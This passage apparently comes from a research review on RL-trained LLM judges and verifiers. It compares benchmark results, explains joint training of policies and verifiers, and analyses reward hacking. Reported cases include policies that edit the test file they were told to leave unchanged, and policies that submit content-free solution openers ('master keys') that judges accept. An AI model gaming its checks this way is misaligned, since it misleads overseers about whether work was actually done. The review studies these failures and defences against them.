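Hong and colleagues come closest to testing the training signal alone. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a human-labeled dataset. They measured their judge's accuracy after SFT on QwQ-32B's reasoning, and again after RL on the same pairs. For comparison, they trained a scalar model and a judge that imitated only the short explanations QwQ-32B gave after its reasoning.

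The test data resemble the training data less from top to bottom. HelpSteer3 has similar sources to HelpSteer2 but is harder and more varied. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors and avoids favoring responses for their style.

| Test data | Scalar model | Short explanations, SFT | Long reasoning, SFT | Long reasoning, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, held out | 75.6 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
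| HelpSteer3 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| RewardBench | 78.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 68.3 | 67.5 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

RL added almost 7 points on familiar data, about 2 on HelpSteer3, 1 on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. If the argument for RL were right, the gains would be larger on unfamiliar data. The scores imply that the familiar test set had only about 350 pairs, so the gain there has a standard error of up to 3 points.

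The pattern was less neat in a second version of the judge, which also rated how much better the preferred answer was. RL raised its score by 1.8 points on HelpSteer2, 3.5 on HelpSteer3, 1.3 on RewardBench and 0.4 on RM-Bench. So RL helped on moderately unfamiliar data, but neither version gained much on RM-Bench.

In this experiment, the big improvement on unfamiliar data came from supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning. Two of the judges in the table were trained to imitate the same model on the same pairs, and differed only in whether they copied its long reasoning or its short explanations. Copying the long reasoning raised accuracy by 7 points on RewardBench and by almost 8 on RM-Bench. Letting the judge trained on short explanations vote 16 times narrowed each gap by only about a point, even though its votes used more text in total.

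RL clearly made the judge more efficient, cutting the average judgment on RM-Bench from 3,229 tokens to 1,799 with no real loss of accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also used their judges to train policies on requests from an older preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with a reference model's. The policy trained with the RL judge won 47% of comparisons, while those trained with the judges fine-tuned by SFT on short explanations won about 41%. But the first policy's answers were about 17% longer, and after a correction for length, all of these policies won about 32%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the requests were too easy to reveal a difference between the judges, which had similar accuracy on that dataset (65% and 64%).

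### Comparisons that change more than the signal

RM-R1 starts from Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are trained first to imitate about 9,000 analyses and then by RL on a larger set of pairs about chat, code and mathematics. Following its prompt, the model writes grading criteria for a chat request, or solves the problem itself if the request has a right answer. The table compares several ways of training the largest model. RMB is another benchmark of preference judgments.

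| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| SFT on reasoning, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| SFT on reasoning, then on verdicts for the full data | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| SFT on reasoning, then RL on the full data | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

The last two judges had the same starting point and the same data, and the one trained with RL scored 7.6 points higher on RMB. But SFT on verdicts also taught the other judge to stop writing out its reasoning, so the two differ in both training signal and output format. The second row helps separate these differences by showing that the judge already scored 72.0% on RMB before the final stage. RL then raised that score by 1 point, while SFT on verdicts lowered it by almost 7, so most of the gap comes from the harm done by SFT.

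RL improved on the second row by 1 to 3 points across the three benchmarks, but it also used more data. The comparison lacks a judge trained to imitate reasoning on the full dataset.

Chen and colleagues also tried RL without imitation. With the same prompt, RL alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for the full recipe. They conclude that RL alone is insufficient, though a difference of 0.6 points is weak evidence. Stability is a better reason to begin with imitation, since the 14-billion-parameter model's reward dropped sharply near the end of training when they used RL alone.

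DeepSeek-GRM, built on Gemma-2-27B, writes its own principles for a case, then a critique, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. Its first training stage was supervised fine-tuning, partly on successful judgments sampled from language models, with the easiest cases removed. Chen and colleagues report that after the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), its score rose from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 67.0% to 69.0% on RMB. The RL stage used 237,000 examples, so these modest gains also include the effect of further training.

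Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same base as DeepSeek-GRM. It scored lower than DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench (81.7%) and much lower on RMB (57.9%). But it did better on PPE, a benchmark based on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. It scored 68.3% on the preferences and 66.7% on the checkable tasks, compared with 64.7% and 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM. Even with 32 samples and an extra model to weigh them, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 67.2% and 63.2%. An RL-trained judge that writes out its reasoning can therefore lose to a scalar model on unfamiliar data, though which does better depends a lot on the benchmark.

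Whitehouse and colleagues used GRPO to train the J1 judges, which are Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. GRPO samples new judgments as the judge changes. Their best baseline, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs, but with DPO on judgments sampled in advance. The comparison therefore tests whether sampling new judgments during training helps. It does not include an SFT judge trained on the same pairs.

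Fresh samples helped the small model considerably. On RM-Bench, J1 scored 73.4% and EvalPlanner 68.1%. At the larger size, J1 scored 82.7% and EvalPlanner 82.1%, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench. J1 also led on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, by 12 points at the smaller size and 3 at the larger. But Whitehouse and colleagues counted a JudgeBench case as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, the same thing J1's training had rewarded. They also used RewardBench accuracy to choose which version of each model to report, so RewardBench is not an entirely independent test of J1.

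J1 beat models trained by SFT on every benchmark. Those models started from the same Llama bases and were trained on 800,000 reasoning texts generated by DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, J1 led by 4 points at the smaller size and 2 at the larger. However, the SFT texts covered general reasoning rather than judging, so J1 also had more relevant training data.

### Starting models and unfamiliar subjects

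Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained scalar models and RL judges on the same dataset of about 40,000 pairs. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. RL from that model was unsuccessful, so the judges started from a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had already learned to reason.

When both were trained on the whole dataset, the RL judge scored 82.7% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, while the scalar model scored 78.5% and 68.9%. With only the English data, they scored about the same on JudgeBench (73.4% and 73.7%). With only the multilingual data, the scalar model scored 9 points higher than the judge on RM-Bench's chat questions. The judge did best in mathematics, where starting from a reasoning model would help most. These results can't show how much RL contributed, because the two models also differed in output form, size and starting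 model. The judge's scores all come from single judgments, and averaging 32 judgments raised its JudgeBench score by 3.5 points.

A judgment also took over 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, and the policies in this project all trained against scalar models. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces that computation with a model that first gives several direct answers, then writes out its reasoning only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of benchmark cases needed no written reasoning. On RM-Bench, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 70.1% and 76.4%, almost the same as RM-R1 at those sizes. Their training combined SFT with a modified GRPO that used a learned scorer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL either.

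Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test on new subjects in *RM-OPD*. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, adding one subject at a time to the training data. RL on mathematics alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions from 86.6% to 96.4%. Accuracy on code, which was not in the training data, rose from 86.8% to 91.6%, but accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Checking a program probably has more in common with checking a proof than with deciding whether a refusal is appropriate. When the training data also included code and safety, accuracy on safety rose to 82.2%, while accuracy on mathematics fell to 92.6%.

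The judge trained on all three subjects scored 58.14% on the chat portion of RM-Bench, slightly below the untrained model's 59.43%. None of the training data covered chat. The percentages match 225 and 230 correct verdicts out of 387, a difference of about five. This is poor evidence that RL did harm, but the large gains in the trained subjects did not carry over to chat.

Another starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, showed no gain from RL when the test questions came from a different source. RL on the same data raised its average RewardBench score from 77.2% to 89.1%, but its average on JudgeBench's mathematics and code questions was 57.9% before RL and 57.8% after. The DeepSeek model, which could already reason at length, gained 10 points on those questions. None of these experiments included an SFT baseline, so SFT may have transferred just as badly, or worse.

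Su and colleagues blame part of the problem on the single reward for a whole judgment. Their remedy, *on-policy distillation*, first uses RL to train a specialist judge for each subject. A new judge then writes its own analyses, and the matching specialist scores every token by

$$\log q(\text{token}) - \log p(\text{token}),$$

where $q$ is the specialist's probability for the token and $p$ the new judge's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the new judge gives it 0.1, the score is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. The judge still learns from its own reasoning, as in RL, but gets feedback on each token, as in SFT.

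With the DeepSeek model, this raised the RM-Bench average over the three trained subjects to 81.3%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary RL on the mixed data. Outside those subjects, the chat score rose to 61.0%, but the new judge scored 65.0% on RMB's pairs of creative texts, below the 67.7% from ordinary RL.

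## Training the verifier and the policy together

Joint training is meant to counter policy-induced shift by updating the verifier on the policy's latest answers as the policy trains. In several experiments, a frozen verifier failed while an updated one of the same design did not, but the clearest of these experiments used verifiers that return only a number. The verifier in *RL Tango* writes out its judgments, but the paper's experiments mainly show that the policy solves more problems, which is weak evidence about hacking.

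### How RL Tango trains two models

*RL Tango* uses separate 7-billion-parameter language models for the policy and the verifier. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solves mathematics problems in marked steps. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, comments on each step, labels it correct or incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. After 40 warm-up steps for the verifier, training alternates three policy updates with one verifier update.

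The policy receives two rewards. A rule compares its final answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0. The verifier's judgments add $+1/K$ for each accepted step and $-1/K$ for each rejected one, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. GRPO normalises the two kinds of reward separately within each group of solutions. A token's step advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, and the total is

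$$A = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{out}} + \alpha A_{\text{step}}.$$

Suppose a group has five solutions of four steps each, the verifier accepts 15 of the 20 steps, and two of the five final answers are correct. The step rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.217, so an accepted step normalises to +0.58 and a rejected one to −1.73. The table shows one solution with a wrong final answer, in which the verifier rejected only the third step. Its outcome advantage is −0.82, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the starting value with GRPO.

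| Tokens in | Judgment | Step reward | Normalised | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | correct | +0.25 | +0.58 | 0.00 | −0.73 |
| Step 2 | correct | +0.25 | +0.58 | −0.58 | −0.79 |
| Step 3 | incorrect | −0.25 | −1.73 | −1.15 | −0.85 |
| Step 4 | correct | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.68 |

The update discourages all four steps because the answer was wrong, and it discourages the third step most. The verifier accepted the second step, but that step's total also drops slightly because it came before the rejected step. By the end of training, $\alpha$ has fallen to 0.001, and all four totals are −0.82.

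The verifier matters much more in long solutions, because the step advantage is a sum. If every solution in the group had 20 steps and the same share of them were accepted, a wrong solution whose steps all passed would have a step advantage of 11.5 at its first token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the total at that token would be +0.42, so the update would make the opening of a wrong solution more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing step rewards amplifies the verifier's errors and that a policy can exploit steps with mistakenly high rewards.

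Dividing by $K$ should stop the policy from gaining by adding steps, but the normalisation can introduce a bias toward fewer steps. Suppose a group has two solutions, one with two steps and one with eight, and the verifier accepts every step. The rewards are 0.5 per step in the first and 0.125 in the second, with a mean of 0.2. Every step of the longer solution is below average, and the step advantages at the first token are +4 for the short solution and −4 for the long one. We can't tell from the equations alone whether this affected the policy in practice. Something similar did happen in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), where a policy rewarded only for its steps learned to put the whole solution into a single long step.

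The verifier also learns by GRPO. It earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict agrees with the rule, and up to 0.8 more for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps, so the verifier has to learn to judge them as a by-product of reaching the right verdict. Its judgments of the steps can still contradict its verdict. In an example from the appendix, a solution to a spelling exercise contains several wrong letters. The verifier correctly marks some of those steps as wrong but then declares the whole solution correct.

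### What the policy and verifier gained

With GRPO, adding the verifier raised the policy's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1% after 200 policy updates. On four benchmarks covering logic, code, common sense and tables, the average rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. The gains in mathematics were about as large with two other RL algorithms, so they are unlikely to be the result of chance in a single run.

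The individual scores are less reliable than the averages. *RL Tango* emphasises that accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition doubled from 10% to 20%, but the test has 30 problems, so the policy solved only three more. MATH-500 is better evidence, with accuracy rising from 74.6% to 81.4%, or 34 more problems out of 500. The policy needed only 60 updates to match what plain GRPO achieved in 200, but that comparison excludes the computation needed for a second model to comment on every solution.

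ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. The table compares the jointly trained verifier with Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model (one that scores each step), and with an ordinary chat model given only a prompt. The two subsets on the right are the hardest.

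| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 |

The jointly trained verifier scores about 15 points higher than Skywork's on the two hardest subsets but lower on the two easier ones, by almost 18 points on GSM8K. This fits the claim that such verifiers generalise better to difficult problems. But the prompted chat model, which had no verifier training, also beats Skywork's on the hard subsets, by about 7 points. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from the base model or from writing out the judgment, rather than from joint training.

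### Missing evidence about hacking

A policy can hack a verifier only to the extent that the verifier controls the policy's reward. In *RL Tango* with GRPO, the rule-based reward has a weight of 0.9 from the start, and the verifier's weight then decays exponentially, partly to reduce the risk of hacking. If the decay spans the whole 200-step run, the verifier's weight falls to 0.01 by the halfway point. In the 20-step example above, the wrong solution's opening would by then have a total advantage of −0.69, so a high score from the verifier would no longer be enough to reinforce it.

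*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests a schedule like this on a model trained to edit video with software tools, with a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the footage. When the weight on the process reward was fixed, that reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. Because the schedule alone can have this effect, a successful run with a decaying weight is poor evidence that the verifier is robust.

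A direct test would compare the verifier's reward with a gold reward throughout training. *RL Tango* reports no such comparison in its main text or appendices, but other papers do. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward on validation data kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell, and using an ensemble of reward models did not fix this. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) uses a stricter design, training the policy on process rewards alone and tracking its true accuracy.

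The one experiment in *RL Tango* with a frozen verifier doesn't fill the gap. It used 1.5-billion-parameter models on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The frozen verifier had received only a few dozen steps of supervised fine-tuning, mainly to learn the output format. The policy's accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 steps and then rose as the weight shifted to the rule-based reward, but it ended below that of a policy trained with no verifier. The policy did best when the verifier was updated too. So inaccurate feedback slowed the policy down, and training the verifier made its feedback useful. This doesn't look like reward hacking, in which the verifier's reward typically climbs while accuracy falls. A fairer test of freezing would start from an accurate verifier.

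### Do random verdicts protect the verifier?

*RL Tango* also argues that sampling the verdicts makes its verifier harder to hack. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer $y$, and let $R$ be the sampled reward, 1 or 0. The average contribution of that answer to a simple policy-gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = p\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

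which is exactly what the answer would contribute if the verifier returned the number $p$. The noise makes single updates less reliable, but it averages out over a long run. Only a lower $p$ reduces the incentive. Reasoning may well lower it, if different analyses make different mistakes, but then the protection comes from better judgment.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this. In a large group, half the answers might be of a kind that the verifier accepts 60% of the time, and half of a kind that it accepts 40% of the time. If the verifier returns these probabilities, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If it samples verdicts instead, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 0.5. An answer of the first kind then has an advantage of +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages +0.2, so sampling makes the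 push towards the favoured answers five times weaker.

So random verdicts can slow exploitation under GRPO, but they slow useful learning just as much, since the arithmetic is the same when the favoured answers are the correct ones. They also can't reverse the incentive. Whatever the verdicts on the other answers, acceptance never gives a negative advantage and rejection never gives a positive one, so an answer that passes more often does better on average. The slowing disappears if the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, and with that version the first kind of answer would average +0.1 under either scheme.

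RL should also make the verifier less random over time. Suppose that a share $c$ of some recognisable kind of solution is correct, and that the verifier accepts this kind with probability $a$. Its average reward for correct verdicts is

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c) = (1-c) + a(2c-1).$$

This is linear in $a$, so the reward is highest at $a = 1$ if most of these solutions are correct and at $a = 0$ if most are wrong. A verifier that can't tell good from bad among solutions of this kind therefore does best by always giving the same verdict. As training moves it toward that optimum, it loses the randomness that helped protect it.

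### How joint training collapses

Two models that learn from each other can also settle into a state where neither learns anything useful, and *RL Tango* describes one such collapse. Early in training, the policy gets most problems wrong, so a verifier that rejects every solution is usually right. If 90% of solutions are wrong, this verifier gets an average reward of 0.9 for its verdicts without reading the solutions.

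The remedy is to give the rarer class more weight in the verifier's updates by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of its class's size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. The wrong solutions still have three times the total weight of the correct ones, down from nine times. This correction was apparently enough, since the verifier's score on training data kept improving.

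Singh and colleagues encountered different problems because their V1 system uses one model for both jobs. The model writes several programs for each coding problem, then compares them in pairs and gives each a score, which the system converts to a value $v$ between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a program that passes the tests and $y = 0$ for one that fails, an obvious reward is the average of $1 - |v - y|$ over the pair. Without further safeguards, the model learned to score everything near the middle. On a pair with one correct program, scoring both at 0.5 always earns 0.5. Scoring one at 1 and the other at 0 earns either 1 or 0, so a model that can't tell which is correct gains nothing on average by choosing between them.

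V1 therefore gives no reward for a score more than 0.2 from the correct value. Hedging now earns 0, while guessing still earns 0.5 on average, so the model has to commit to a judgment and can then learn from the result.

The other collapse involves both roles. If the comparisons include pairs of two wrong programs, the model may drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong ones, because these are very easy to reject. It earns the full verification reward by scoring two empty programs 0 each. V1 prevents this by comparing only pairs with at least one correct program.

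Training the model to compare programs also made it better at writing them. In V1, the joint model split eight samples per problem equally between writing and comparing, while a baseline used all eight for writing. The joint model still solved more problems at the first attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 on CodeContests. But V1 does not test resistance to hacking in the usual sense, because the reward for writing programs comes from running the tests, not from a verifier that the policy could fool.

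### Updated verifiers that return a number

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, the earlier method that *RL Tango* criticises. PRIME updates its verifier during training, but the verifier writes no judgments. It is an implicit reward model, an idea that *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) had extended to single steps. PRIME uses it to reward every token, and the token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. After each batch, a rule labels the policy's solutions as right or wrong, and the verifier learns by ordinary classification to give the right ones higher totals. Frequent updates are practical because no one has to label steps.

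Cui and colleagues also compared frozen and updated versions of the same verifier. The frozen verifier started with high accuracy on the policy's solutions but became less accurate as the policy changed. The updated one became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better. A verifier that started as a copy of the initial policy also beat one that had first trained on 500,000 additional examples. Being close to the current policy seems to have mattered more than the amount of earlier training.

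As in *RL Tango*, a rule-based reward also guided the policy here. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *Think-RM*) removed that reward. Its reward model is a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a probability that the solution is correct. That probability is the policy's only reward, apart from a small KL penalty.

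With the classifier frozen, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed around step 120, just as the training reward shot up to nearly 1. With the classifier updated at every step, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The final results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, show the size of the difference:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No RL | 38.5 |
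| Frozen classifier | 24.8 |
| Updated classifier | 42.7 |
| Rules alone | 42.2 |

A Qwen model showed the same pattern. The paper gives an average of 38.9% for its frozen run, but the five scores listed beside it average only 29.2%. The comparison between frozen and updated runs is the clearest evidence that updating can prevent hacking, because both begin with the same classifier. The classifier's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed at about 89.7% throughout the updated run, even though updating greatly changed how it behaved when the policy was trained against it.

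It is less clear how the updates achieve this. Each one pairs a policy solution that the rules accept with a wrong version written by another language model, and trains the classifier to score the accepted solution higher. The pairs never include the policy's own exploits labelled as mistakes, so Hong and colleagues may be right that the moving decision boundary closes loopholes, but they haven't shown which part of the update does so. The practical gain is also small, because using the rules directly as the reward lowered accuracy by only half a point.

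The experiments above had a nearly reliable check on the final answer. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used a check that the model could tamper with. A 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given integers to reach a target. It returned one file with its solution and another with the test, which it was told to leave unchanged. The reward came from running the returned test, so the model could earn it by editing the test instead of solving the problem. After supervised fine-tuning on example solutions, ordinary RL led to hacking rates above 96%, with or without a KL penalty.

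The VARL method adds a discriminator, a classifier that learns throughout training to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations. In this experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations. The reward is the verifier's 0 or 1 multiplied by the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. The policy's true accuracy went from 20% to 60%, nearly matching a policy trained with the correct test.

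The likely explanation is that an exploit gives itself away by becoming common. For a given prompt, the ideal discriminator returns

$$D = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

where $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of an output $z$ among the demonstrations and under the policy. About 10% of the demonstrations edited the test. If 90% of the policy's outputs do so, an edited test gets $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest solution gets 0.9, so honesty pays nine times as much. At a hacking rate of 10%, both would get 0.5 and the pressure would vanish. The measured rate was well below that, so the formula can't be the whole story.

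Multiplying the two signals worked better on this task than adding them. When Damani and colleagues added them, a hacked solution still earned the verifier's point even if the discriminator had detected it. They also warn that the method won't always prevent hacking, since here an edited test file was easy to recognise and most of the demonstrations contained no hacks. In a separate experiment on story writing, a discriminator that read the full stories relied on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short as each model adapted to the other. Giving the discriminator summaries of the stories made training more stable.

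### Updating or generating?

The five systems differ in what the verifier outputs, where its new labels come from, and whether it had to resist exploitation by a policy.

| System | Verifier's output | Source of fresh labels | Verifier's share of the policy's reward | Evidence that fresh training helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | written judgments | answer-checking rule | small and shrinking | beats a weak frozen verifier on a toy task |
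| PRIME | a number per token | answer-checking rule | shared with the rule | beats the same verifier frozen |
| Cooper | one number | rule, plus altered solutions | all, apart from a KL penalty | frozen classifier collapses, updated one does not |
| VARL | one number | demonstrations | multiplied by a flawed test | no frozen discriminator in the main comparisons |
| V1 | scores for a pair | program tests | none | fresh programs beat old ones |

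In V1's comparison, the same model learned to judge either its current programs or programs that its initial version had written. Judging current programs gave better results on every benchmark. Updating the verifier thus seems to help whether it writes text or returns a number. The best evidence for resistance to hacking comes from Cooper and VARL, which both use discriminative classifiers trained by supervised learning, a combination that should be fragile according to *RL Tango*.

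The evidence that written judgments add a benefit beyond updating the verifier is much weaker. It comes mainly from *RL Tango*'s comparison with PRIME, in which both policies started from the same model and used the same data. The policy with the generative verifier averaged 49.5% on the five mathematics benchmarks, and PRIME's averaged 44.8%. Seven problems account for 4 of those 4.7 points: three on AIME 2025 and four on AMC 2023, which are both very small tests. On the two larger benchmarks, the lead was about 2 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of written judgments from that of training the verifier with RL. *RL Tango* calls PRIME vulnerable to hacking because its rewards are deterministic, but doesn't measure whether PRIME's policy hacked them. A proper test would compare a written-judgment verifier with a numerical one, running each both with and without updates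 during training.

Updating the verifier also requires trustworthy labels for new answers. If the rule in *RL Tango* accepted a wrong answer, the verifier would be rewarded for accepting it too. VARL avoids this dependence but needs demonstrations that are mostly honest. For tasks such as giving advice, where no program can check the answer, someone would have to keep judging the policy's latest outputs, and how well that works is untested in these five systems.

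Suppressing an exploit also doesn't mean that the policy has lost it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained a model on a reward with three kinds of loophole. When the experimenters closed two of them, hacking shifted to the third. In another run, 80 steps of training on the correct reward cut the hacking rate to 3%, but when the old reward came back, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Exploits could also return when the verifier is trained jointly with the policy. Once the policy stops using an exploit, fresh answers no longer contain it, and the verifier may gradually forget to reject it. Keeping some old exploits in the verifier's training data would be an easy precaution.

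## Content-free answers that verifiers accept

In several training runs, policies learned to submit answers with no content, such as a single symbol or the opening line of a solution with nothing after it. Language-model judges marked these answers correct even though the judges had a reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled verdicts makes a judge much harder to fool this way, and adding empty answers labelled as wrong to the training data removes most of the remaining errors on fixed tests. Huang and colleagues also recommend verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker, and one of the worst training collapses happened with a judge that wrote only its verdict.

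### The run that exposed the problem

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with RL on 30,000 questions collected from the web. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty.

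After training, the policy answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with the same short phrase, which introduces reasoning but gives none, and nearly all the others with similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

Language models often begin a worked solution with a line of this kind, so the policy probably only had to stop there. The phrase also works on most questions, and *Wrong the Same Way* hypothesizes that a wrong answer is most likely to spread when it does.

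Whether a policy switches to an empty answer also depends on how often its genuine attempts are rewarded. If genuine attempts are rewarded on a share $a$ of the questions and the empty answer on a share $f$, the empty answer gets more reward on average whenever $f > a$. Switching to a phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time would therefore raise the average reward of a policy that solves 40% of its questions, but lower that of a policy that solves 95%. The switch can start on hard questions even when $f$ is small overall, because GRPO strongly reinforces an empty answer when it is the only answer accepted in its group.

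This reasoning fits the results of a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), one of 58 studies of verifier errors that Gupta and Joshi (2026) review in *Checking the Checkers*. The experiment used arithmetic tasks and deliberately flawed verifiers. When a verifier rewarded wrong answers that contained a certain word, the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When another such flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, presumably because solving the problems earned more reward.

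### Which judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten content-free inputs, which they call "master keys". Four contain no words, and the other six are stock solution openings in four languages. None of them answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives each judge's false positive rate in percent, averaged over the ten inputs. Multi-subject and NaturalReasoning contain general questions, and the other three sets contain mathematics, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME).

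| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

A verifier that rarely accepts empty answers on one kind of question may accept them more often on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost none on the Multi-subject set, where GPT-4o was fairly vulnerable, but on AIME problems Claude accepted 28% and GPT-4o under 4%.

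The averages also obscure the inputs that matter most in training, because one successful input is enough for a policy to exploit the verifier. General-Verifier, a small reasoning judge fine-tuned to check answers, accepted 14.7% of the empty answers on AIME overall, but 87.0% for one of the ten inputs.

A list of banned phrases would not solve this. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to three of their English phrases, and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted these 5% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the question set.

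All the judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi repeated several of these rates but gave none for newer commercial models. Current models may do much better or have different weaknesses.

### Teaching a judge to reject them

As a fix, Zhao and colleagues propose Master-RM, a judge trained on an expanded version of the data used for an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 160,000 responses, each labelled YES or NO. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one says that to solve the problem, one must find two sets and then their intersection. They labelled all of these truncated answers NO, checked that none matched the ten test inputs, and fine-tuned the same base model on the combined 180,000 examples.

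Comparing the three stages shows where the improvement came from. All the judges in this table give only a verdict, although the untrained one had a slightly different prompt.

| Training data | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 |
| 160,000 labelled answers | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
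| The same and 20,000 truncated answers | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary labelled answers had already removed most of the problem. Truncated answers helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the rate for the worst input from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels for the 160,000 answers came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had rewarded the collapsed policy, but its weakness didn't carry over, probably because most of the answers it labelled were genuine attempts.

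The repair did not make the judge reject more good answers. On 500 ordinary answers, Master-RM's agreement with a majority of five human annotators was $\kappa = 0.90$, almost the same as Multi-sub RM's 0.91. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 on the same answers, although it accepts two thirds of content-free answers. Agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore a poor indicator of this weakness.

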